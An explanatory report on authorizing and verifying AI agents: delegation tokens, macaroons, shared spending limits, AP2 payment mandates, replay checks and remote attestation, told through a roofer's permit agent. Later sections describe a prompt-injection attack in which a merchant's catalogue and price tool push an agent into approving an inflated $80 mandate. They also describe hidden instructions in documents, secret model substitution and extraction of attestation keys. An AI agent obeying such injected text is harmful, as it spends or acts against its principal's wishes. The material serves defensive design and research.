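With the on-behalf-of token, the city relies on its own login server's record that the office manager agreed. South and colleagues propose that users sign the delegation themselves. The user first logs in to an OpenID provider and registers the agent there. The registration could happen in the background when she creates the agent on a vendor's site. She then issues a delegation token, so that the agent has three tokens to work with:

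| Token | Purpose | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Identifies the person | The same information as in an everyday login, signed by the OpenID provider |
| Agent-ID token | Identifies the agent | At least a unique identifier, and possibly its documentation, capabilities, limitations and links to other AI systems |
| Delegation token | Authorizes the agent to act for the person | References to the other two tokens, the limits of the authority and the conditions under which it is valid, signed by the user |

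In the permit case, the delegation token might authorize the agent to amend permit 4417 and pay the fee by Friday. It could include a short task summary, which the city might use to direct the agent to the right form. It could also include one address where the city can check whether the office manager has withdrawn the agent's authority and another where the city can log what the agent did.

The delegation token's references link it to a specific ID token and agent-ID token. Each reference can be a hash of the token it refers to. If a thief copies the delegation token and submits it with his own agent's ID token, the hash won't match and the city should refuse the request. For a genuine request, the city confirms that the ID token and agent-ID token are valid and match the references, and that the office manager signed the delegation.

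Any service that trusts the OpenID provider could accept these tokens. The roofing firm might therefore use the same arrangement with the city, the county and its timber supplier, whereas a token from the city's login server works only with the city. The agent-ID token would also help in South and colleagues' telemedicine example, because it could show that the physician's agent reads only text, so the portal could have a person review the video. For people with several agents, South and colleagues suggest User-Managed Access, an OAuth extension that lets a user set the rules for all of their agents in one place.

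The design requires the office manager to have her own private key, which few customers of a permit office have today. The city also needs evidence that the matching public key belongs to the person identified in the ID token. If the OpenID provider vouches for that match, a dishonest provider could vouch for a false key, and the user's signature would add less protection than it seems to.

An ordinary ID token is also meant for a specific recipient. If the office manager logged in to the software company's site, her token is meant for that company, and a city that follows the normal OpenID rules should reject it. The city could make an exception or ask the provider for a token of its own, but either would require more than the everyday login the proposal builds on.

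South and colleagues also assume that the agent's owner controls its keys, as with an app on the owner's phone. The roofing firm rents its agent from the software company, so the software company controls the keys. The city would have proof that the office manager authorized the agent, but it would still have to trust the software company to use those keys only for her.

### Verifiable credentials as an alternative

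South and colleagues compare their tokens with verifiable credentials, which could serve the same purpose. OpenID Connect generally relies on a central provider to issue tokens and confirm they are valid. With verifiable credentials, the office manager or the firm could sign a statement about the agent directly, and the city could check it without contacting one. Eichholtzer compares such a credential to a sealed letter of authority that an official can check without an internet connection.

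Credentials can also reveal less information. If the agent only has to show that the firm has a roofing licence, a suitable credential lets it do so without disclosing the office manager's name and email address. A central provider doesn't necessarily learn that the firm contacted the permit office, either.

The main argument for OpenID Connect is that companies already use it. Tested software already exists for renewing tokens, withdrawing them and restricting each one to a particular recipient. According to South and colleagues, programmers would have to redo much of this work for credentials. They also worry about the overhead of checking a signature or looking up a distributed ledger each time a credential is used. The objection to signature checks is weak, because the permit system has to verify a signature on the on-behalf-of token too. A ledger lookup could be slow, but a credential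 doesn't need a ledger.

They favour a combination in which the agent-ID token contains a verifiable credential with more detail about the agent. Services that support only OpenID could still process the token, and others could also read the credential. This seems sensible for the permit office, which could accept the state board's contractor licence as a credential and keep its existing login system.

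### Does a client identifier name the software or the running copy?

The example token has a `client_id` for the software company's product and an `act` value for the roofing firm's agent. Neither identifies the copy that sent the request at 9.40, so the city couldn't block that copy alone.

OAuth has never settled how specific a client identifier should be, partly because there are several ways to get one. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, describes the original arrangement, in which a developer registers an application with a service and receives an identifier for it. Every copy of the application can then use that identifier. With dynamic registration, a program registers itself when it first contacts a server, so each copy can get its own identifier. But anyone can register under any name, and South's white paper criticises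 dynamic registration for producing large numbers of anonymous clients.

*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) makes the client's identifier a web address where the city can find a description of the software. This ties the client to a domain, much as Web Bot Auth ties a key to one. Because a thousand copies of the software can share one address, the identifier again points more to the software than to a particular copy.

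People were already arguing about how to identify individual instances of a client when clients were mostly ordinary apps. *Client Instances of An Application*, a 2013 message to the OAuth mailing list, supported a standard way to do this but argued for keeping it out of dynamic registration, because most users of dynamic registration wouldn't need it. Agents have made the need more common. *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* points out that containers and agent processes start and stop continuously, often on a customer's machines, so an investigator can't tell from the client identifier which of them made a particular call.

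The OAuth group and WIMSE, an IETF group that works on identity for workloads (running processes), discussed the question again in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that the session covered the assumptions behind client identifiers, and that the field has often been imprecise about whether they identify software or an instance of it. She doesn't report a decision. She also doubts that everyone in a transaction needs to know both the software and the instance, because knowing which software made a request doesn't help much in deciding whether to allow it.

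One possible compromise is to identify both the software and the running copy, or instance, of it. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a signed statement that identifies the instance. In the text published in June (IETF, 2026), the client identifier refers to the software in general. The instance is identified in the `act` field if a user has delegated authority, or in `sub` if it acts for itself. The login server also ties the token to a key that the instance holds.

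This would work well for the permit office's logs but less well for consent. The office manager can't approve a copy that doesn't exist yet, and she won't want to approve a new one every few seconds. She can approve the agent that the software company set up for her firm. But if one login server puts that agent's identifier in `act` and another puts the running copy's identifier there, the permit office can't treat the two servers' tokens alike. After a bad request, for instance, the office might try to block agent 61 but, with tokens from the second server, block only a process that ended a minute earlier. A standard would have to ensure that the office gets both identifiers, labeled so it can tell them apart.

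### Which proposals are still active

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), the best-known on-behalf-of draft, added a field called `requested_actor` to the link that opens the login page, so that the office manager could approve a particular agent. The last version dates from August 2025, and the draft's status page lists it as expired in February 2026. The draft addressed a problem with older on-behalf-of systems, in which one service passes a user's request to another. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, explains that the user in those systems had already decided what she wanted by clicking a button, whereas an agent decides much of it for itself. WorkOS says that Microsoft's on-behalf-of system now adds information about the agent and is in production, but it works mainly among Microsoft's own products.

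Several newer drafts cover similar ground, with expiry dates in 2027:

- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, combines user consent, an identified agent instance and tokens tied to a key, mostly with existing OAuth methods. It expires on 3 March.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions to carry evidence of a user's consent between organisations. It expires on 7 January.
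- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, covers platforms that run many agents under one client identifier, and adds details such as the model and the environment in which it runs. It expires on 5 January. The instance draft on which it builds has already given way to a replacement.

These are individual proposals, which anyone can submit. Parecki and Smith's work on client identifiers is further along because the OAuth group has adopted it as its own draft. Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) cautions that discussion in the group doesn't make a proposal a standard.

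In October 2026, Meta and Sierra published a first draft of the Personal Agent Protocol. According to Help Net Security, the protocol lets a business verify an agent and give it a session tied to that agent's key. Descope's product already supports the draft and keeps the customer and the agent separate in its tokens and logs. NIST's October principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, also distinguish an agent from the people it works for. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

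## How can delegated authority be limited, passed on and withdrawn?

The example token from the city's login server gives the roofer's agent permission to read permits, amend them and pay fees. It doesn't specify a permit or an amount, so the agent could amend any permit the firm holds and pay any fee the city charges. The office manager only wanted the agent to amend permit 4417 and pay $120.

### Turning an instruction into a rule

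She could narrow the agent's authority in two ways. Task scoping specifies what the agent may do, such as "amend the permit for the rotten boards". Resource scoping specifies the data, tools and accounts it may use, such as permit 4417 and one of the firm's cards. South and colleagues recommend starting with resources, because an ordinary program can compare a permit number with a list but can't easily determine whether an action counts as dealing with rotten boards. Resource limits also restrict tasks, since an agent that can't open permit 4418 can't amend it, whatever instructions it has read.

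Administrators can already write such rules in languages like XACML, for access to computer systems, and ODRL, for the use of digital content, but few office managers could. The rules also get long when they cover many resources, and a rule written for the city's website may not work on the county's. Plain language is easier, but a model may interpret "don't touch anything sensitive" differently from the person who wrote it. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be an agent's only limits.

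They propose combining the two. The user writes an instruction, a language model translates it into a formal rule, and the user corrects and approves the rule before it takes effect. Suppose the office manager writes, "Add the rotten boards to the Elm Street permit and pay the fee by Friday." The model might produce this rule, in an invented format:

```json
{
  "agent": "agent-61.software.example",
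  "allow": [
    { "action": "permit:read",  "permit": "4417" },
    { "action": "permit:amend", "permit": "4417", "fields": ["boards"] },
    { "action": "fee:pay",      "permit": "4417", "max_usd": 120 }
  ],
  "expires": "2026-12-04T17:00",
  "otherwise": "ask"
}
```

A computer can enforce every line of this without a language model. The last line sends any request that the rule doesn't cover to the office manager. But she never mentioned $120, so the model must have found that figure elsewhere, perhaps in the city's list of fees. It could have picked the wrong fee or left out the maximum. A rule with no maximum is still valid, so the computer wouldn't report an error. South and colleagues leave the accuracy of these translations to future research, and for now the user has to catch the mistakes.

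The agent may also need something that nobody thought to include. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete. The roofer's agent might open the amendment form and find that the city wants a photograph of the damage, which is in a folder the rule doesn't mention. The survey describes MiniScope, which chooses permissions to fit the agent's proposed plan, and Progent, which requires approval before the agent's rules can allow more. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent should open the folder, and that often means asking the office manager.

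### Asking too often

Each question gives her a chance to stop a mistake, but frequent questions make her less likely to read any of them. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue. South warns in a white paper that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and that people will start approving requests by reflex. At ten seconds each, 1,000 requests would take the office manager almost three hours. If she approves them without reading, the city gets a genuine record of her consent, but it is poor evidence of what she wanted.

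The white paper suggests setting limits such as a budget in advance and interrupting the user only for unusual requests. With a method called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the agent can pause while the office manager receives a request for approval on her phone. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult. If the system flags too many requests, she is back to approving everything, and if it flags too few, a harmful request can go through without her approval.

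The white paper also suggests letting users approve a goal in ordinary language, such as booking travel for a conference, and having software turn it into specific permissions. Users would have to answer fewer questions, but this brings back the risk that the software will translate the goal badly, and users may never see the resulting rule.

### Giving a sub-agent less authority

Suppose the roofer's agent delegates one fee payment to a sub-agent, which doesn't need authority to amend anything. Attenuation is the rule that a sub-agent may receive less authority than its parent but never more. Without it, an agent could escape its own limits by starting a sub-agent with more authority.

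With OAuth Token Exchange, the parent asks the city's login server for a narrower token. The server knows about every token it issues, which makes them easier to withdraw later, but each one costs an extra request. Macaroons are a kind of token that the parent can narrow by itself, without contacting the server. A macaroon is a list of lines followed by a code:

1. The city's server writes a line that identifies the token. It computes a code from that line with a keyed hash, a hash that nobody can compute without a secret key.
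2. The server adds a line that limits the token to permit 4417. It computes a second code from this line, using the first code as the key. It gives the agent both lines but only the second code.
3. The agent adds a line that limits the token to paying a fee of up to $120. It computes a third code, using the second as the key, and gives the sub-agent all three lines but only the third code.
4. When the sub-agent sends its request, the city's server starts from its secret key and recomputes the codes in order. If the last code matches, the server checks that the request satisfies every line.

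The sub-agent can add a fourth line to narrow the token further. It can't remove the third line, because it would need the second code, which it can't work out from the third.

A thief who copies the sub-agent's macaroon can still use it to pay the fee, but for nothing else. The lines also don't show which agent added each limit. South's white paper calls for the service at the end of a chain to be able to verify every step back to the original user, which a basic macaroon doesn't allow.

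The cryptography guarantees only that a sub-agent's authority is no wider than its parent's, so it can't correct a parent's authority that is too wide. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task and then issues macaroons. If it misjudges the task at the start, every sub-agent in the chain could receive authority the office manager never meant to give.

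### When sub-agents share a limit

Attenuation also doesn't stop several sub-agents from overspending together. Suppose the firm allows its agent $500 in fees this week, and the agent gives two sub-agents tokens with that limit. One wants to pay $300 for a permit to leave a dumpster in the street, and the other wants to pay $400 for a new roofing permit. Both requests arrive at the same moment:

| Step | Check of the $300 request | Check of the $400 request | Recorded spending |
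|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spending so far is $0 | Spending so far is $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $300 is within $500, so allow it | $400 is within $500, so allow it | $0 |
| 3 | Pay $300 | Pay $400 | $700 |

Each check is correct by itself, but the firm spends $700. The payment system reads the balance in one step and records the payment in another, so it can check a second request against the old balance before it records the first payment. To prevent this, the system must check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. It then reserves money for whichever request arrives first and refuses the other, because only $200 would remain after the $300 request and only $100 after the $400 request.

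*Provable Authority* (2026) includes such a step in its Authority Protocol. Blackburn, Hines and their colleagues, who wrote the paper, are executives at ChainIT, which has its own payment platform, and they describe a design without testing it. In their example, an agent has $5,000 left of its monthly limit when two requests for $4,000 each arrive, and the system accepts only one. If a payment needs a person's approval, the system reserves the money before asking, so no other request can use it while the person decides.

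A lost connection can leave the system unsure whether a payment went through. If it releases the reservation, the firm may overspend, and if it tries again, the firm may pay twice. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to find out what happened to the first payment before it submits another.

The firm could avoid needing a shared record by giving each sub-agent its own limit of $250, so that together they could never spend more than $500. But the system would then refuse both requests, even though the firm had enough money for either. A shared limit is more flexible, but it requires one system that records every payment. The city can't enforce it if the agent also pays fees to the county, so the firm's card company or the software company would have to keep the record.

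### Withdrawing authority from a chain of agents

Suppose the office manager cancels the agent's authority on the city's website at 9.42, but the agent's token doesn't expire until 9.50. If the permit system checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will accept the token for another eight minutes. It could check the token with the login server before every request, but this would slow each request down, and the agent's requests would fail whenever the login server was down.

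Sub-agents make this harder, because the agent may have created narrower macaroons for them at 9.41 without telling the login server. If the city checks these itself, it can refuse them all, because every copy still contains the line that identifies the original. But if other organisations check the tokens, each has to learn about the cancellation. South's white paper calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". It recommends the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol for telling other organisations about security events almost immediately, but it works only if every organisation in the chain supports it.

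The white paper also suggests limiting how many times a credential works. A sub-agent authorized to make one payment can make at most one, even if news of the cancellation arrives late. For a fast agent, this is a better safeguard than a short expiry time, because the agent could make hundreds of payments in eight minutes.

Blackburn and colleagues vary the check on an agent's authority according to the risk. For a small payment to a familiar payee, the payment system may rely on a recent signed record that the authority was still valid. For a new payee or a large sum, it has to check the authority's current status. If a bank accepts records up to ten minutes old, an agent could keep making small payments to familiar payees for up to ten minutes after the office manager cancels its authority.

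A cancellation can also withdraw too much authority. If the payment sub-agent also works for the firm's inspections agent, stopping it entirely would interrupt work that the office manager still wants. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that maps delegations as a graph and withdraws individual links. A shared sub-agent keeps its access as long as at least one valid path leads to it.

Withdrawing authority doesn't reverse what an agent has already done, so the city would still have an amendment filed at 9.40. Zhou and Zhang also warn that a sub-agent may keep working after its parent has changed plans, and that a delayed action may take effect after someone has withdrawn approval for it. A payment scheduled for midnight should be checked again at midnight. An agent that has lost its authority may still be registered with the city and able to request a new token. The white paper recommends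 deleting a compromised agent's registration as well as cancelling its credentials.

### Tying a payment to one purchase

A limit of $120 controls how much the agent spends but not what it buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first released in 2025, can tie the agent's authority to the contents of one purchase. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

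Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent needs two signed authorizations, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may make the purchase, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for it. If the permit office accepted AP2, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The agent fills in the amendment, and the city returns a signed statement of the permit number, the work and the $120 fee. This is the checkout.
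2. The agent puts a hash of the signed checkout into both mandates.
3. A screen called the Trusted Surface displays the purchase to the office manager, and she approves it. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this screen.
4. The company that holds her card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential for the purchase.
5. The city compares the hash in the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, then takes the payment. The agent gets a signed receipt for the purchase and another for the payment.

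If anyone changes the fee or the permit number, the hash no longer matches. The payment companies can check the hash without seeing the details of the permit. AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature method that gives a different result each time. Otherwise, identical checkouts would produce identical hashes, and a payment company could work out the details by comparing them with a table of likely purchases.

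If the office manager may not be available when the agent is ready to pay, she can sign open mandates beforehand, with limits such as a maximum amount and a list of payees. The mandates also contain the agent's public key. When the agent has a specific checkout, it signs closed mandates with the matching private key, and the city and the payment companies check that the purchase is within her limits.

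*ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of payments, points out that AP2 allows a total budget and a maximum number of payments. Like the $500 limit on fees, these limits can fail if an agent uses one open mandate for two purchases at once. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. A manipulated agent could ignore this rule, so according to *ActWithin*, AP2's guidance for programmers describes ordinary software that controls the agent's signing key and blocks overlapping purchases.

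The current specification does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identify 48 threats to AP2 v0.2, including several agents using the same open mandate at the same time. They rate mandate reuse at 6.3 out of 10 for single-agent systems and 6.7 for multi-agent systems.

Blackburn and colleagues describe Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way to authenticate agents to merchants. If the permit office used it, the office would have evidence of which agent was trying to pay, but it would still need something like AP2's mandates to show that the roofing firm had agreed to the payment.

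### Using the same mandate twice

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted at eBay, investigates a gap in the first version of AP2. A mandate had a signature and an expiry time, but the specification didn't require anybody to check whether an agent had already used it. An agent might resend a mandate by accident because it hadn't received a reply, or a thief might copy one from a log file. The specification also didn't require a strict check, at the moment of payment, that the mandate had gone to the intended merchant, which matters when many merchants share a payment processor.

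Lan and colleagues built a program that checks mandates before they reach the merchant. It first hashes details such as the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, and compares the result with a hash in the signed mandate. It then checks that the mandate's nonce hasn't been used and records it, in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass.

They tested the program with simulated agents and a mock merchant. For comparison, they wrote a basic checker that looked only at signatures and expiry times, along with two others that each added half of their solution:

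| Checks | Same mandate sent again | Mandate redirected to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Accepted | Accepted |
| Signature, expiry and single use | Stopped | Accepted |
| Signature, expiry and context | Accepted | Stopped |
| All four | Stopped | Stopped |

A single-use check alone can't stop a redirected mandate, because a thief may be the first to use it. The full program stopped all the attacks, while the basic checker stopped none. In one comparison with a sample of 5,000, the full program also rejected no legitimate requests.

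The percentages are less impressive than they look, because the basic checker couldn't detect reuse and was bound to score zero, while the other program had a rule against each attack in the test. The experiment is better evidence that the two checks serve different purposes and take little time. At 10,000 transactions a second, checking a mandate took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, most of it spent verifying the signature, which any checker has to do.

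The program also has to store used nonces. Lan and colleagues measured a peak of about 12 megabytes and concluded that storage depends on the peak transaction rate, not the total number of transactions. But the test lasted only 10 seconds, so the program never stored more than about 100,000 nonces. They recommend keeping each nonce for 60 seconds. At the same rate, the program would store about 600,000 nonces in about 72 megabytes, which is still little for a server. The program rejects any mandate older than 60 seconds, so an agent has to get its mandate signed just before it pays.

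Google released AP2 v0.2 in April 2026 with defences against replay. According to Aviv and colleagues, a closed mandate may now authorize only one purchase, and the parties that check it must reject copies. The results from eBay therefore give merchants a reason to implement those checks properly, but they don't show that the current version lacks them.

### When somebody manipulates the agent

A mandate can pass all these checks and still authorize something its principal didn't want. Lan and colleagues concede that their program can't stop a legitimate agent that somebody has manipulated into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purpose. An attacker can do this with prompt injection, without stealing a key or forging a signature.

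Aviv and colleagues could find no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built a test system and attacked it. In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 while she is away. A sub-agent should warn her if the proposed mandate goes beyond her request, but a change to its prompt now lets it accept exceptions that the context seems to justify. The merchant then takes advantage of this:

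1. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may require authorization for up to $80.
2. Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and doesn't name a payee.
3. The agent copies the range into the open mandate and leaves out any restriction on who may receive the money.
4. The sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and gives no warning.
5. The Trusted Surface displays the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout, and the user approves it.
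6. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

Every signature is valid, and the price is within the limit the user signed. The attack works only if the merchant controls both the catalogue text and a tool the agent uses, and the sub-agent's rule is already weak. The attackers also built the test system themselves, so it is a poor guide to how often the attack would work in a real shop. But the user saw the $80 limit and approved it anyway, as one would expect from somebody who relies on software to warn her.

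Aviv and colleagues propose that the Trusted Surface show the exact maximum, indicate when the payee is unrestricted, and refuse any amount above the user's own limit. They also propose that ordinary software decide when to warn the user. A merchant could tell the agent its price, but nothing the merchant wrote could justify raising the limit.

Narrow limits reduce the damage that a manipulated agent can do. South and colleagues argue that resource limits hold even if somebody tricks the model, because the model doesn't enforce them. Under the rule for permit 4417, hidden instructions in a supplier's PDF couldn't get the roofer's agent to cancel the permit or send $5,000 to a stranger. They could still get it to enter the wrong number of boards, because its job requires permission to enter that number.

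When the risk is larger, a person can approve the exact transaction. Blackburn and colleagues compute a hash of the payer, payee, destination account, amount and other details, and attach each approval to that hash. In their example, a finance director sends $60,000 to a supplier, and the company requires a second approver for payments above $25,000. If a fraudster changes the supplier's bank account after the director approves, the hash changes and her approval no longer applies.

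Jane's company lets an agent pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month without her approval. If the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, Jane and a second person have to approve the payment, and their approval doesn't raise the agent's limits for the next one. This should reduce approval fatigue, since people review only the exceptions. It doesn't protect the company if Jane believes a well-made fake invoice, because she will then approve the payment the fraudster wants.

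A payment system can also check the agent's authority immediately before it sends the money. Under the Authority Protocol, the agent never has unrestricted access to the company's bank account. When it proposes paying a $3,800 invoice, separate software checks the vendor, the limits and the current status of the agent's authority, then reserves the money and issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. The software that contacts the bank recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send, so it can catch changes made after the earlier checks.

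These checks might not detect that a number came from a malicious document. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that checks the source of sensitive values before an agent uses them. The roofing firm could require every payee's account number to come from its own vendor list. A number from the supplier's PDF would then fail the check, even if the agent had accepted it as correct. This addresses prompt injection more directly than a hash does, but only for values whose source the firm can name in advance.

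The number of boards has no such source. The agent might take it from a foreman's text message, a photograph or the supplier's PDF, and any of them could be wrong. The office manager could catch an error if she read the form before approving it and remembered the right number.

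## Can an agent prove which model it runs, or that it is an AI at all?

Suppose the software company advertises that its agents run on the AI laboratory's best model, then switches the roofing firm's agent to a cheaper one. The agent still has its private key and access token, so the city's server accepts its next request as before. The cheaper model may be more likely to write 14 boards instead of 40, but neither the city nor the firm can tell from the request that the model has changed.

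An agent's signing key doesn't reveal that its model has been switched, since even a script with no model can sign with it. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, point out that a compromised machine can also still present a valid certificate. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, secretly replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo in a simulated group of organisations, and checks on keys and certificates stopped none of the attempts. The substitute did the agent's job, so its behaviour didn't reveal the switch either.

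### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a computer give an outside party signed evidence of the software it is running. The usual method relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system can't read or change a program inside it.

Suppose the software company runs the agent in such an environment, along with an open model whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) sit on the company's own server. The city could then check both in six steps:

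1. When the agent's program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program hashes the file of model weights before using it and adds the result to the evidence.
3. The city sends a new, random nonce.
4. The hardware puts the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the agent's public key for this connection into a report, and signs it.
5. The city checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the hardware's manufacturer.
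6. The city confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement and the hash of the weights with the values it expects.

The manufacturer's certificate prevents the software company from signing a report with its own key, and the nonce prevents it from reusing an old report. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), if everything matches, the city has evidence that the machine started with the approved software in a genuine protected environment.

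A careless design could leave out step 2. The measurement covers the code and settings that the environment starts with, but the weights may be in a separate file. If the program loads that file without checking it, two different models will produce the same measurement.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment with a TPM, a security chip that keeps a running record which software can add to but not rewrite. The researchers added a value to this record to stand for the model. When they changed the value, their checker marked the result "Contested" instead of passing it. They didn't hash any actual weights, so the experiment doesn't show how long that would take for a large model.

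The signed report also includes a hash of the agent's result. If the permit office received such a report with an amendment for 40 boards, nobody could change the number to 14 without invalidating the report. But the office couldn't confirm the number by running the model again, because the model may give a different answer.

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need protection of their own. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's protection works only alongside a protected environment on the main processor. In June, Intel (2026) documented a service that attests the GPU and that environment together, for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips.

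### Tying the report to the agent's connection

A dishonest software company could use one properly configured server to answer attestation requests while another server, running the cheaper model, fills in the forms. Every report would be genuine and fresh but would describe the first server, not the one filling in the forms.

The public key in step 4 prevents this. The protected program generates the key pair and never releases the private key, so the city knows that the program in the report is the one at the other end of the connection. The company could write a program that relays messages for the cheaper server, but that program would have a different measurement.

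One existing method, RA-TLS, puts the report inside the certificate that a machine presents when it opens an encrypted connection. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), this lets the other side check the software and agree on encryption keys in one procedure, which is simpler and less prone to programming mistakes than doing them separately.

Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose a way to request a report after the connection is already open. The agent could look up inspection dates without one, and the city could ask for a report only when the agent tried to pay. The agent can reply in either of two ways:

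- It sends the raw evidence, and the city forwards this to a verification service and waits for a verdict. The draft calls this the background-check model.
- It gets a signed verdict from the verification service itself and shows that to the city, which the draft calls the passport model.

Either way, the city has to match a value in the reply with one it computes from the connection. The draft doesn't allow attestation to replace the ordinary certificate check, because the city still needs to know whose machine it is. The draft dates from 2 November 2026, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

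A report also gets out of date, since the software company could change the agent's tools or permissions an hour after the check, with the same connection still open. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore want an agent to provide new evidence before a payment or another high-impact action. They concede that some risk remains, because something could still change between the new report and the payment.

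### What a matching measurement leaves open

The measurement is a long string of digits, so somebody has to tell the city which strings are acceptable. If the software company publishes the expected value itself, a match shows that the company is running the program it claims to run, but not what that program does. The company could also publish the source code in a form that produces the same measurement whoever builds it. An auditor could then read the code, build it and give the city the value.

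*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system designed with this in mind. It protects routers, the services that many agents use to pass requests to the companies that run models. The part that handles message contents is only 851 lines, so an auditor can realistically read all of it. The researchers planted ten violations of AEGIS's security rules in the code and asked two ordinary coding agents to look for them. One found eight and the other all ten. If an auditor misses a flaw and approves the code, the flawed program will pass attestation every time.

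The roofer's agent is probably much longer than 851 lines, and its measurement would change with every update. Someone would have to approve each new version before the city could accept it. The AI laboratory would also have to publish a hash of its model's weights. Even a laboratory that keeps its models secret could do this, because the hash wouldn't reveal the weights.

But the software company probably doesn't have the laboratory's weights. Many agents send their questions to a model on somebody else's servers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to let a developer prove that its agent uses a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and answers. The protected environment measures the guardrail and the code around it, then loads the developer's agent, which stays private. In the paper's experiment,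 the agent's model, GPT-5.1, runs on somebody else's servers and isn't part of the measurement.

The measured code can at least verify that it has reached the genuine server of the company that runs the model. For the roofer's agent, this would show that the question went to the laboratory, but the city would have to trust the laboratory about which model answered. If the question passes through a router, the agent can't tell whether the reply came from the laboratory or was substituted. AEGIS protects against dishonest routers and adds about six milliseconds to each request, but Xie and colleagues assume that the company running the model is honest.

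Jin and colleagues tested their system by tampering with it. Verification caught a modified guardrail in all 10 attempts, and a modified report or answer in all 100 attempts at each. Protection had a moderate cost in time and a larger one in server rental:

| | Ordinary server | Protected environment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer, first set of questions | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds |
| Writing an answer, second set of questions | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds |
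| Producing a report | – | 0.098 seconds |
| Checking a report | – | 0.005 seconds |
| Server rental per hour | $0.0104 | $0.192 |

The rental is about 18 times higher, mainly because the environment has to keep everything in memory, but 19 cents an hour is not much for an agent that files building permits.

The proof is only as useful as the guardrail. When Jin and colleagues tested one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, it caught 54% of unsafe content, and a valid proof could have accompanied everything it missed. The guardrail's code also has to be public, so a dishonest developer can study it and design an agent that gets past it. The researchers therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

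Measuring the model itself has the same limit, because prompt injection can mislead an agent running exactly the code and weights the city approved.

Attestation also moves the city's trust from the software company to the chip manufacturer. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers physically tapped a server's memory traffic. In some cases they extracted the secret keys that sign attestation reports, even from fully updated machines with Intel and AMD processors. Someone with such a key could sign a report for software that isn't running. The researchers also used extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI software outside any protected environment.

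The attack requires physical access to the server. The software company has that access if it owns the server, so the requirement protects the city from a remote hacker but not from the company, which is the city's concern. If the company rents the server from a cloud provider, it probably can't get at the memory, but the city then has to trust the provider's staff.

### Checking the model without special hardware

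Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) performs a similar comparison in ordinary software. An organisation issues each of its agents an identity token that can list the approved model and tools, along with a hash of the agent's standing instructions. The agent attaches a signed report of its current setup to every request, and the recipient compares the report with the token to check whether the agent still has the setup its organisation approved.

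Nguyen and Husain evaluated the idea in a simulation in which agents handled student records. They ran each attack with five models and five different wordings, three times each, or 75 trials at every stage. This table shows the share of attempts that ATI or the agent's own model stopped:

| Attack | No defence | Checks on keys and certificates | Check on the agent's setup added |
|---|---|---|---|
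| Replace the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool with a harmful version | 79% | 81% | 100% |
| Rewrite the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 27% (inferred) | 100% |
| Hide instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% | 52% |

The agents' models often refused to use the harmful tool, which explains the high figures before ATI checked anything. Hidden instructions succeeded about as often with the check as without it, because they don't change the agent's setup.

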